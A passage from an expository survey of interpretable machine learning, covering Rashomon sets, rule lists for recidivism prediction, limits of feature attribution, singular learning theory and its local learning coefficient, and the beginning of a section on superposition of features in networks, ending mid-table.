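The bound therefore doesn't establish whether the best small tree is accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, looked for a way to judge this before starting a difficult search for a simple model. They built on Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. Breiman, the statistician who had challenged the margin theory of boosting, called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

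The Rashomon set contains every model in a hypothesis class whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of the lowest. If the best model has an error of 20% and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model with an error of at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

If a complex class of models contains a simple class, and at least one simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one, a learner can search only the simple class and still do almost as well, with far less data. Such a simple model is more likely to exist when the Rashomon set is large. To illustrate, Semenova, Rudin and Parr treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 460 includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%.

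They concede that this example is artificial, and their measurements confirm it. In their experiments, a "large" Rashomon ratio was about 10⁻³⁷ per cent. A random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to include a good one, whereas there are only about 3 × 10¹¹ trees with three levels of questions about 20 features.

The argument therefore depends on simple models being well spread through the complex class. Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, and small changes to a model change its loss only slightly. Then the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it, and a larger set usually fits more balls. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of polynomials, where a large enough ball around a complicated curve may include curves of lower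 degree.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested the idea on 38 datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling trees of depth seven, and trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees. Wherever the ratio was large, the five models' training accuracies were within about 5 points of each other, and the models did about as well on new data. But the five sometimes performed alike when the measured ratio was small, so similar performance only suggests that the Rashomon set is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends this comparison as a rule of thumb, because running five standard programs is much easier than searching for the best simple model. The tolerance also matters, because a loss of 5 points may be unacceptable in a medical test.

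### Why noise favours simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that Rashomon sets are often large because the labels are noisy. Whether a person falls ill or commits a crime within two years depends partly on chance, so even the best model makes many mistakes.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. If we flip each label with probability ρ, a model's expected error changes from e to e + ρ(1 − 2e). With a quarter of the labels flipped, a complex model's error rises from 10% to 30%, and a simple model's rises from 20% to 35%. The difference halves from 10 points to 5, which brings the simple model within a 5-point tolerance.

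Semenova and Chen's team describe a longer path from noise to simplicity:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. For the complex model above, it rises from 0.09 to 0.21.
2. Higher variance makes the training error a less reliable guide. The main term in their bound on the generalisation gap grows with the square root of the variance, here by a factor of about 1.5.
3. An analyst who sees this larger gap on validation data switches to a simpler class of models.
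4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are good, so an even simpler one may do as well.

Their experiments support several of these steps. On four datasets, the tree depth that did best in validation fell as they added noise. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was higher for simpler classes of trees or linear models. As they flipped more of the labels in 12 datasets, up to 25%, the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. They concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight bounds.

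How strongly this supports using a simple model depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes are random, the simple model in the example is 5 points less accurate. If the noise comes from clerical errors in the labels, the simple model is still 10 points less accurate at predicting the true outcomes, but the noisy test data show only half of that gap. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also describes a case the argument does not cover, in which a complicated function determines every label without noise.

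### Predicting recidivism with three rules

Predicting recidivism, or whether a defendant will reoffend, is a noisy problem of this kind. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses 137 questions and gives scores from 1 to 10, with 8 to 10 labelled high risk.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a much simpler model. It predicts that a person will reoffend within two years if the person is:

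- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts that everyone else will not reoffend. This approach was right 66.5% of the time on data held out from training, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. It also matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

Finding the best rule list is hard because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. The team's program, CORELS, minimises a score, which is the training error plus a penalty for each rule, and it can discard many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has a score of 0.34. If the opening rules of another list already mislabel 35% of all the training examples, the program discards every list that starts with those rules, because later rules cannot undo the mistakes. It usually finds the best list in seconds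 and proves within about ten minutes, for the training data only, that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a lower score.

This result is good evidence against the claim that accurate prediction requires a secret formula. It is weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because COMPAS itself may be fairly simple. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) conjectures that the general score adds up a separate contribution from each input, with a nonlinear dependence on age that contradicts the documentation. The match with random forests is better evidence for the Rashomon argument. The comparison with COMPAS also reduces its ten-point score to a yes-or-no answer, which discards information that a judge might want.

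Neither model is very accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an earlier experiment in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. The predictions were right 62% of the time, close to the 65% reported for COMPAS, although the article questions whether the comparison was sound.

A readable model can also be unfair. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Angelino and colleagues found similar racial disparities in their own model. Defendants can at least see that their model relies on age, sex and prior offences, and can challenge those choices. But the team warns against using such models to set policy, because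 they do not identify causes or account for the different harms of false positives and false negatives.

The best rule list is also only one of many good ones, which together are called the Rashomon set. If a court objects to the use of sex as a feature, an analyst can search this set for an equally accurate model without it. Recent algorithms make this easier for small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces the good trees progressively, so a user can stop early. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) approximates the set with orders of magnitude less time and memory, and usually recovers almost all of it.

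### Replacing a complex classifier with a shallow tree

Sometimes a practitioner has an accurate but unreadable classifier and wants a decision tree that gives the same answers. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a shallow tree can do this. They fix a set of simple tests, such as which side of a line a point lies on, and measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of tests it applies to any one example.

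In this theory, a classifier is approximable if, for every data distribution and every ε above zero, some finite decision tree disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the data. It is interpretable if, in addition, the tree depth needed has a limit that depends only on ε and not on the distribution, at least once ε is small enough.

A classifier that accepts points inside a circle of radius 1 illustrates three cases. If the tree's tests are all vertical lines, no tree can approximate the classifier well on every distribution, because a tree gives the same label to all points directly above one another. With lines in any direction, a tree can reach any accuracy on a given distribution, but it needs more lines as the data concentrate near the circle, so no single depth is enough for every distribution. If no data lie between radius 1 and radius 1.1, a regular octagon fits in the gap, and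 a tree that checks the octagon's eight sides makes no mistakes on any such distribution.

Bressan and colleagues proved that when the set of tests has finite VC dimension, these are the only three cases. If any limit of the kind in their definition exists, even one that grows as ε shrinks, then so does a constant one that doesn't depend on the accuracy or the distribution. The particular tree may still have to change with both.

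The proof uses boosting. Suppose that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d beats guessing by at least γ. A vote of a fixed number of these trees can then reproduce the classifier on any finite set of points. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and continuing this way with the remaining trees, turns the vote into a single deeper tree. VC theory extends the result from a finite sample to the whole distribution.

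In practice, the theorem means that a tree's depth on one dataset is a poor guide to whether a shallow replacement exists in general. If the tree has to keep growing as the data move closer to the classifier's decision boundary, its depth may have no limit. Even if a constant limit exists, a tree that deep may be far too large for a person to read. A related bound, which also covers tests with infinite VC dimension, limits the depth to (d/2γ²) log(1/2ε). For d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, this is nearly 600 levels, even with natural logarithms. Bressan and colleagues also leave open how much data or computation it takes to find a suitable tree.

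### Images and language

Most of the evidence for simple models comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A photograph's columns would be pixels, and no short list of questions about single pixels identifies a cat. The labels on photographs also depend on the pixels in a complicated way, and they contain little noise because people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. Semenova, Rudin and Parr warned that the depth-seven trees they used to measure the Rashomon ratio might be unsuitable for images.

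Language is a harder case for the noise argument. Text is so noisy that unavoidable uncertainty made up most of the predicted loss in the scaling-law example, but developers still gain a great deal from larger models. For simple models to be competitive, the simple class must closely approximate the good complex models, as well as the data being noisy, and nobody has found a readable class that does this for language.

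### Limits of feature attribution

People who keep a complex model often try to explain its individual predictions with feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution. SHAP, a popular method, uses Shapley values from game theory. It averages the change a feature makes to the prediction over all combinations of the other features. A set of 30 features has more than a billion combinations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so programs usually approximate the scores.

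Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even exact scores can mislead. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and another common method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output on a set of baseline examples. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

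Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and it predicts a 50% chance of approval for one applicant and an average chance of 40% for baseline applicants. Completeness then requires the score for income to be +10 points, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's chance. The applicant therefore can't use the score to decide what to do.

The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the example fixed and changes it far away to give the feature any chosen score. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the example, that some baseline examples lie outside this neighbourhood, and that the model class can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, a user who relies only on the scores cannot guarantee predicting how the model responds to changes in the feature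 better than by random guessing.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and attribution scores might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the example, such as its gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

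They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then testing it directly. The lender can change the applicant's income and run the model again. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they calculate that n random trials detect a response of size ε to changes of up to δ in one feature with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give about 92%. When features may act together, the number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features. Ten features need roughly 20,000 trials, and by the same reasoning twenty need about 200 million.

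Correlated features can make attribution unreliable even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) connects the problem to the Rashomon set. When two features carry almost the same information, such as age and years since leaving school, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking must change if a developer retrains and gets the other model, so a ranking can stay stable only by leaving the two features tied. The paper's computer-checked proof shows that no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every feature) at once.

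A large Rashomon set therefore helps someone looking for a readable model, but it makes importance scores from any single model less trustworthy. An analyst who wants to know whether age matters for recidivism should calculate its importance in many good models and report the range.

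## Singular learning theory as a tool for reading trained networks

Many settings of a neural network's weights compute exactly the same function, which is an even stronger kind of redundancy than a large Rashomon set. Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this redundancy. Researchers who use it hope the measurements will show when a network acquires a new ability and which of its parts are responsible.

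### Why redundant weights break classical statistics

Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the parameters fits best and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. As the data accumulate, the posterior (the probability distribution over settings given the data) narrows to a bell curve around that setting. Each parameter then adds ½ ln n to the complexity penalty, where n is the number of examples.

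Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight x and then by a second weight y. If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to x²y². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so no amount of data can determine both weights. Classical formulas use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move in each direction. Here the matrix is zero in some directions, so formulas that divide by its values fail.

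Statisticians call such a model singular, and ordinary neural networks are singular too. One source of redundancy is that the layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled in ways that change its norms but not its outputs. A network may also have units that contribute nothing, or several units that compute the same thing.

### Measuring complexity by volume

Watanabe's theory replaces the number of parameters with a measure of volume. Take all the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and see how fast their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero. In general,

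V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby settings are almost as good.

For the bowl-shaped loss x² + y², the low-loss settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, half the number of weights. For x²y², they form a cross around the two axes. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

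| Loss limit ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each hundredfold cut in ε shrinks the disc by a factor of 100. The cross shrinks by a factor of only 5.9 with the first cut and 7.1 with the second, and the factor slowly approaches 10 with further cuts. Both models have two weights, but the one with the cross is effectively half as complex.

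*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of bits needed to halve the remaining error. Halving ε halves the disc's area, which takes one bit. When directions act separately, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, each in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and an unused direction adds nothing.

A large network has many solutions, so researchers use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is based only on the volume near one trained solution. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes, the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates near the solution. Norms and most sharpness measures lack this advantage.

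### How a posterior switches solutions

The coefficient also determines how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against simplicity. For a region of weights around a solution with loss L, Watanabe's free energy is

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

leaving out smaller terms. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a coefficient lower by 5. With n examples, the complex solution gains 0.01n from its accuracy and loses 5 ln n from its complexity. These amounts are 10 and 34.5 at 1,000 examples, so the simple solution is favored. They are equal at about 4,170 examples. Going from 10% below that number to 10% above it changes the odds from about 40 to 1 for the simple solution to about 40 to 1 for the complex one, so the learner switches abruptly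 even though the data increase gradually. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is favored once n is large.

Watanabe also proved, under technical conditions, that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. For a classical model with a million weights, λ is 500,000, but a singular model of the same size can have a much smaller λ and so a much smaller excess loss. This may be one reason huge networks generalise, though the result applies to Bayesian learning, not gradient descent.

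### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that explores the neighbourhood of the trained weights w* at random:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*).

Here β controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, the sampling method, moves the weights slightly at every step in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of examples, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards w* with strength γ. If many weight settings near w* have low loss, the average loss rises little and the estimate is low.

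For a bowl-shaped loss without the pull, the sampler wanders farther in shallow directions than in steep ones, and each direction raises the average loss by exactly 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½ per direction, as the theory requires. With the pull, a direction of curvature μ contributes

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ).

When nβ = 636 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 10 contributes 0.49 to the estimate, while one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.03. A real network has curvatures of many sizes, so its estimate depends on these settings as well as on the network.

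The sampler is also not guaranteed to converge, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out, and it is hard to tune when the true coefficient is unknown. Mathematicians have exact coefficients for deep linear networks and some other simple models. For three-layer networks with smooth nonlinear units, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound.

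The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers want to track it throughout training. Away from a minimum, the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than w*, so the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of abrupt switches in ordinary training (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*). They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with 50,000 parameters that solved artificial regression problems. They estimated the LLC throughout training and marked a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing.

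This divided the language model's training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned longer common sequences. In the third and fourth it built an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Prior Art" has appeared once and "Prior" appears again, the circuit predicts "Art". The circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Heads that look at the previous token formed first, followed by the induction heads that use their output.

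The regression model first learned to give the best answer possible without using the examples in its input. It then learned to use those examples, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem in its training data. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the runs with different random seeds.

These results suggest that the LLC detects real changes, but the test was lenient because Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries first and then searched many measurements for matching changes. They found a match for most stages. The LLC also fell in some stages, whereas the switch in the free-energy example can only raise it. Hoogland and colleagues accept that other kinds of transition are possible, and they treat the Bayesian theory only as an analogy for training.

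George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues then applied the method to single attention heads in the same 3-million-parameter model. They varied one head's weights at a time, held all the other weights fixed, and tracked each head's coefficient over training. They used these results and ablation, which means switching a head off to see what the model loses, to sort the 16 heads by function. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Structural Inference* that five heads belong to the induction circuit, six mainly help to predict common sequences, and some help to match brackets.

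### Susceptibilities

A single number per head measures how tightly the data constrain that head, but not which data do so. In April 2025, Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities to link heads to particular kinds of data. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is its response to a small magnetic field. A network component's susceptibility is the change in its average contribution to the loss when the data change slightly, for example to include a little more computer code.

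Measuring this response does not require retraining. For component C and a single token in its context, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. φ is the rise in overall loss when only C's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. After subtracting each head's mean, a negative value indicates that changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to hurt its prediction of this token. The head therefore probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction.

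Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head and separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the remaining 11. The same circuit appeared in this pattern in all four models they trained from different starting weights. The third pattern was loosely related to bracket matching.

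The second pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it is unlikely to be an accident. Random signs would give the right split in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. However, Baker and colleagues already knew which heads to expect. Identifying an unknown circuit this way and then confirming it by ablation would be more impressive. They also concede that nobody understands well how the sampler's settings affect susceptibilities.

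### Choosing data to change what a network learns

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in its data, then researchers can run the calculation backwards to find data that produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet introduced this idea, which they call patterning, in January 2026. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each measured property and one column for each training example. A small change dh in the weighting of the examples then changes the properties by dμ = χ dh. The smallest reweighting that produces a chosen change is

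dh = χ†dμ,

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied the training weight of the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two. This confirmed the prediction, but it was an easy one to make, because most of these tokens were in repeated sequences and a model is unlikely to learn to continue repetitions if training doesn't reward it for doing so.

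In the second, harder experiment, small transformers learned to accept correctly nested brackets, such as (()()), and reject others. The training data contained no sequences like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of each solution's LLC to each training example. One type of sequence, correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()()))), made the nesting solution more complex than the counting one.

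They added more sequences of this type and trained 100 new models. On the excluded sequences, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly, average accuracy fell from 31.0% to 0.4%, so every model had learned to count. Adding a second type, chosen to favour nesting, raised it to 49.7%. Both rules give the same answers on all the added sequences, so the new data did not directly show which rule was right. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC can help predict what a network will learn.

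But one half of the experiment did not work for the reason Wang and Murfet expected. They had chosen the second type to make counting more complex, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, and more so for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation that assumes small changes.

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet, in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), applied the method to a practical problem. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training, and these often prefer long or heavily formatted answers to correct ones. Wang and colleagues started from Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They reweighted its training pairs to reduce this bias and then retrained it. RM-Bench, their main test, has an Easy part in which the correct answer is the more elaborate one, a Hard part in which the wrong answer is,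 and a Normal part in which the styles match. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard part and fell by 14.0 on the Easy part. This was the intended result, because a model that relies less on style loses its advantage when style points to the right answer. With 15 targets, which also distinguished subjects such as code and chat, overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points. The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in Llama 3.1 8B,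 a model with a different design.

Wang and colleagues also used the method to investigate a side effect, a sharp drop in accuracy on questions that touch on safety but deserve an answer. They traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation experiment.

This result is useful, but it is limited evidence for the theory, for two reasons. First, the targets were the losses on RM-Bench, so part of the gain may be specific to that test, and accuracy on the separate RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points. Second, the measured properties were ordinary losses, not the LLC or any internal part of the network. With losses, susceptibilities amount to a Bayesian version of influence functions, an older tool for estimating how each training example affects a prediction. The main comparison is with SteerRM, a method that edits the model's internal features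 without retraining and gained up to 13.2 points on the Hard part, so it doesn't show what singular learning theory adds to ordinary influence functions.

### Turing machines with known structure

Researchers can rarely check an interpretation of a neural network against the truth. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses simple machines whose workings are completely visible. A Turing machine follows a table of rules that specify what to do for each combination of a symbol and an internal state. The paper gives these machines a smooth loss by letting each rule be uncertain, so that a machine near the original sometimes carries out the wrong instruction.

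They proved two theorems about the matrix of susceptibilities. The first covers machines in which no intermediate state is used for both accepted and rejected inputs. Under the theorem's conditions, certain blocks of the matrix have rank at most 2, which means that all the rows in a block are combinations of two of them. The second covers machines whose rules stay the same under a particular relabeling of the symbols and states. The matrix then has the same symmetry.

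Snikkers and colleagues also studied 38,019 machines that gave the same answers on a finite set of test strings. Machines that kept the two kinds of input apart formed a large cluster of their own. The converse of the first theorem also held in this collection, where every machine with suitable low-rank blocks kept the two kinds of input apart. They also constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect structure that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, cannot.

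These results show that the shape of the loss can carry information about an algorithm as well as its answers. Their relevance to neural networks is indirect. The machines had at most five states and only read from left to right. The researchers also chose how errors enter the rules, and that choice determines the shape of the loss.

### A comparison at a billion parameters

Most of these experiments came from one overlapping group of researchers, mainly at the organisation Timaeus. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the approach on a larger model, Pythia-1B. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares the geometry of the loss with a circuit that they had identified separately. Pythia-1B is a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints.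 Its 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested strings. Ji and colleagues ablated and restored the network's components and identified a circuit of 26 that reads the brackets, tracks which are open, and produces the answer. Removing the part of the activity that tracks open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference.

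They then tested the standard sampler. With the usual settings, it moved weights by about three times their typical size. None of the 48 sampling runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. The estimated coefficient was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 test conditions, depending on the settings, because the sampler's downhill steps had in effect trained the model further on brackets. The choice of task was therefore part of the problem, since general pretraining had not brought the model to a minimum of the bracket loss. But keeping the sampler in the region required a pull about 7,000 times stronger, which overwhelmed the loss that the sampler was meant to measure.

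Ji and colleagues therefore used a different loss, the divergence from the model's original predictions, which is smallest at the trained weights by construction. They also used a sampler and direct calculations of curvature that stayed in the safe region. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between a component's estimated LLC and the effect of ablating it was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among feed-forward blocks. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although that test had only 177 positions and the team had not identified a circuit for it.

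The result also depended on the scale used for the weights. When Ji and colleagues let every weight vary by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to its typical size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC does not depend on such choices, so the estimates also measured something else.

That something else was mostly ordinary curvature. The estimated LLC ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The Fisher trace is the total curvature over all of a component's weights, and calculating it doesn't require singular learning theory.

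Ji and colleagues also asked whether geometry and ablation effects change at the same times during training. The next table gives median rank correlations between changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, weight size and training step. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the typical ablation effect across the whole model.

| Measure | With the component's own ablation effect | With the model-wide ablation effect |
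|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (total curvature) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Approximate count of steep directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace mainly follows a trend that all the components share. The count of steep directions is closest to the theory's idea of complexity and gives more information about the particular component. But for the 26 components in the circuit, its correlation with their own ablation effects was only 0.09. As these components became more important, they had stronger effects along directions that were already steep, which doesn't change the count. The third measure unsurprisingly does best, because it measures the effect of slightly reducing a component's output, and ablation reduces the same output to zero.

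Two further results weaken the case for the LLC itself. The count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in the sampling parameter and never levelled off, so the method didn't yield a single coefficient. The correction for the shape of the loss beyond simple curvature was typically about 0.03% of the estimate at the highest setting sampled directly.

The theory should add most when components are redundant. Consider the function a + b − ab with a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Someone who ablates one weight at a time would conclude that neither matters. Near a = b = 1, the squared error is (a − 1)²(b − 1)², which has the same form as x²y², so the joint geometry reveals that each weight's effect depends on the other.

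Pythia's eight first-layer heads are redundant in a similar way, since removing them all together does far more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of the separate effects (correlation 0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03). A more elaborate measure of how pairs of components interact correlated weakly with the pairs' joint ablation effects, at 0.14 to 0.16, though this was stronger than the correlation of about 0.05 for control pairs.

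Ji and colleagues conclude that the two descriptions of the network correspond term by term, but their numbers support a narrower claim, that curvature contains information about which components matter for a task. The part of the theory specific to singular models added little in this network.

### Objections and replies

Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and developers stop it long before it could explore the alternatives. The free-energy formula also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas researchers watch a network over training steps. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two is an unproven hypothesis. They cite 2021 work by Chris Mingard and colleagues that found some support for it, and argue that their own bracket experiment adds more. Hoogland and colleagues mention that in small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input,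 Bayesian inference and gradient descent both jumped between the same kinds of solution.

Proponents can also reply that measuring a trained network doesn't require the hypothesis. Baker and colleagues sample only around the weights that training produced, and the shape of the loss there is a property of the network regardless of how training reached those weights. This is a good defence of the LLC and susceptibilities as measurements, but it doesn't justify using the free energy to predict which solution training will reach. Patterning with the LLC depends on that prediction.

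Another possible objection is that the clearest results come from models with a few million parameters or fewer. Baker and colleagues expected no major obstacle to studying larger models, apart from the computation needed to sample each component separately. Researchers have since estimated LLCs in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the reward-model experiment reached 27 billion by transferring weights. So the calculations can run at this scale, but the standard sampler failed in Pythia-1B, which raises doubts about what they measure there. Hoogland and colleagues did get stable estimates in their small models when they pulled the sampler strongly enough towards the trained weights.

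The most serious objection is that simpler measures may reveal the same structure, though proponents have some direct evidence against this. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, standard Hessian statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities correlated very little with a token's loss or with the effect of ablation on it, so they did not merely duplicate those measures. The loss x²y² and the Turing-machine example prove that curvature at a single point can miss structure.

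In practice, it apparently missed little in Pythia-1B. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Hoogland and colleagues followed whole models with a sampler that explores a wider neighbourhood, while Ji and colleagues measured single components very close to the trained weights. Running both methods on the same small models would show whether the LLC detects the training stages because of singular geometry or because its sampler explores a wider neighbourhood.

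## Sparse coding theory and the search for features inside networks

Singular learning theory assigns numbers to a network's components, such as its attention heads, but these numbers don't identify the concepts the network uses. Many interpretability researchers look for those concepts as features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer outputs). Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, so examining neurons one at a time often doesn't isolate a feature. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers used the theory of sparse signals to propose an explanation for such neurons and a way to separate the mixed features.

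### More features than dimensions

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with m. Features represented by these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because each active feature also produces a weak signal for many others. This interference does little harm if few features are active at once.

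The smallest example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The layer can store h = x₁ − x₂ and then read off the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is exact when only one feature is active. When both are, they partly cancel. Alternatively, the layer can store x₁ alone and always guess the average for x₂. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is p²/3 for sharing and p/3 − p²/4 for dropping x₂:

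| Chance that a feature is active | Error, sharing the dimension | Error, dropping one feature |
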